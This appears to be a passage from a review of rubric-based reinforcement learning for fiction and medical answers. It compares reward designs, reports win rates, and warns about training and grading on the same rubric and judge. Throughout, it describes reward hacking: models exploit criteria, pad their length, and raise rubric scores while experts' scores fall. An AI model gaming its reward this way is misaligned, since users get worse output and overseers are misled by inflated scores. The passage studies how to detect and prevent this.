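Motwani and colleagues changed the criteria during training to try to keep models from exploiting them. When they trained models on a single criterion, performance on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they introduced 13 criteria one at a time, every 100 steps, starting with following the prompt and ending with originality. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The judge compares each story with the other seven on each criterion instead of scoring it, and a story's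 reward is the weighted share of comparisons it wins.

Three creative writing professionals each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. But human judges never compared this method with training on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that it works better than a fixed rubric comes only from model judges. This table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model to the untrained one on two story benchmarks.

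| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Fixed rubric, scores, some criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| One criterion at a time, scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| One criterion at a time, comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from replacing scores with comparisons. Adding the criteria gradually then raised the win rate by only 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other. It also kept the model's output more varied, and it helped more in Creative Writing v3's own ranking, where it raised the rating from 1195 to 1577.

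Motwani and colleagues conclude that the order of the criteria matters little. They may be right, but they have too little evidence to be sure. On FictionBench, three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, all at least as high as the planned order's. On Creative Writing v3, the same three orders gave 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%. Each figure seems to come from about 40 pairs of stories judged seven times each, so it could easily be off by 15 points.

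### Keeping quality and constraints apart

Liao and colleagues, whose method penalizes any text that breaks a constraint, also tested rewarding only quality or only obedience to constraints. A model trained only for quality wrote longer and longer answers, averaging over 1,400 tokens, and its accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. A model trained only to obey constraints wrote worse. The share of its answers that beat the best of six strong models' answers, as chosen by experts, fell from 3.9% to 1.2%.

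They calculate the penalty separately for each group of answers:

penalty = (*n* × (highest offending score + margin) − sum of all scores) ÷ number of texts that comply

Here *n* is the number of texts in the group, and the margin is how far below the group's average every offending text must end up. In the earlier example of three answers, a margin of 1 gives (3 × 9 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4.

Human readers judged 200 answers to Chinese writing prompts in fiction and many other genres. The paper's abstract reports a 72.75% win rate with experts, but the results give 45.5% against training on quality alone and 33.5% against a fixed average of quality and constraints, with ties counted separately. The 72.75% equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That would be a win rate with ties counted as half a win only if the method never lost, or if 45.5% were really the margin of wins over losses. The 33.5%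 is more useful because it compares the method with another way of combining the same two scores, and it suggests a smaller advantage than the abstract does.

### Letting the writer see the rubric

*Writer-R1* puts more effort into its criteria than into its scoring formula. For each writing request, a model proposes 15 to 20 qualities, merges them into five to eight, and describes several levels of performance for each. The writing model receives this rubric before it starts, both during training and afterwards. The reward is the total of the marks divided by the maximum, so a text can still make up for failing one criterion with points from another.

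Four experts graded the results without knowing which model had written them. The smaller model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 out of 1, and the larger one's from 0.592 to 0.741. The experts used WritingBench's criteria instead of the training rubrics, which makes the result more convincing. But these scores cover all kinds of writing, not just fiction. The trained models also had a rubric to work from, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

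The benchmark's own judge gave the smaller model 0.84 for literature and art, up from 0.64. Another judge, GLM-5.1, gave it 0.48, up from 0.39. GLM-5.1's scores were lower both times and rose by less than half as much.

### Which defenses have evidence behind them

Most of the direct comparisons between defenses come from medicine. The table shows what each change to the reward did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

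| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Heavier weights and penalties | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Rewritten groups, most vetoes removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with vetoes | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall mark, using the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

**Vetoes** added 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. They look more useful in the small-edit test, where recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points with vetoes and by 1.4 with grouping alone. A fiction rubric could have a veto such as "fails if the last paragraph explains the lesson", but the researchers didn't test vetoes separately on writing.

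Heavier penalties didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests. But only 2.6% of the criteria concerned needless tests, and nothing penalized padding, so this was a weak test of penalties for unwanted content. Liao and colleagues' penalty worked better, perhaps because its size adjusts to each group of answers.

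**Rubric dropout**, which leaves out criteria at random during training, has had mixed results in fiction. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, it raised the win rate by about eight points on FictionBench and lowered it by about six on Creative Writing v3. The tests used so few pairs that both changes could be due to chance, and no human readers judged the stories.

**One overall mark** is the simplest alternative. It hides how much each criterion counts, but it did as well as the full grouping method in medicine. In a single run on writing, it scored 66.0 from a judge using four general criteria, compared with 64.1 for ProRubric, 59.9 for grouping the original criteria and 58.4 for the weighted sum.

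A builder can also use the rubric to choose examples for the model to imitate, instead of using it as a reward. The researchers trained another copy of the model on answers that a rubric had picked as the best of six. This copy scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model, and its coverage matched ProRubric's. On the two writing benchmarks, imitation did about as well as the weighted sum, and with the larger model it scored 43.8 on Creative-v3, compared with 38.9 for the sum and 43.1 for ProRubric. These results may be due to the examples being better than anything the small models could write, and imitation lowered the larger model's score on a hard science test from 42.9 to 31.0. Still, imitation is probably the safest place to start for a builder with a good collection of stories.

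### Using one rubric to train and to grade

A model's score on the rubric it was trained on is weak evidence of quality, because training reinforces whatever raises that score, even if it makes the writing worse. A rubric that ranked models sensibly before any of them trained on it may therefore stop doing so afterwards. The same can happen to a leaderboard that publishes its criteria if developers train on them.

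The judge needs to change as well. When a judge from the same family as the one used in medical training graded the answers, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the physicians' score fell by 8.2. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers, coverage rose by only 5.5 points and the physicians' score fell by 28.1. Keeping the familiar judge would have hidden most of the damage, even with the right criteria.

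So the final grading needs a different judge and criteria that the training never used, preferably written by people who haven't seen the training rubric. Keeping criteria out of training may mean giving up some improvement. When the researchers added a criterion about answering the question and staying within its scope, the physicians' score under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. But that criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check, so the higher score is less independent evidence that the answers were better. For the smog letters, a builder could train on the ten criteria and then ask editors who have never seen them to compare letters from before and after training.

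The first comparison should come early, because in a repeat of the medical training, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.
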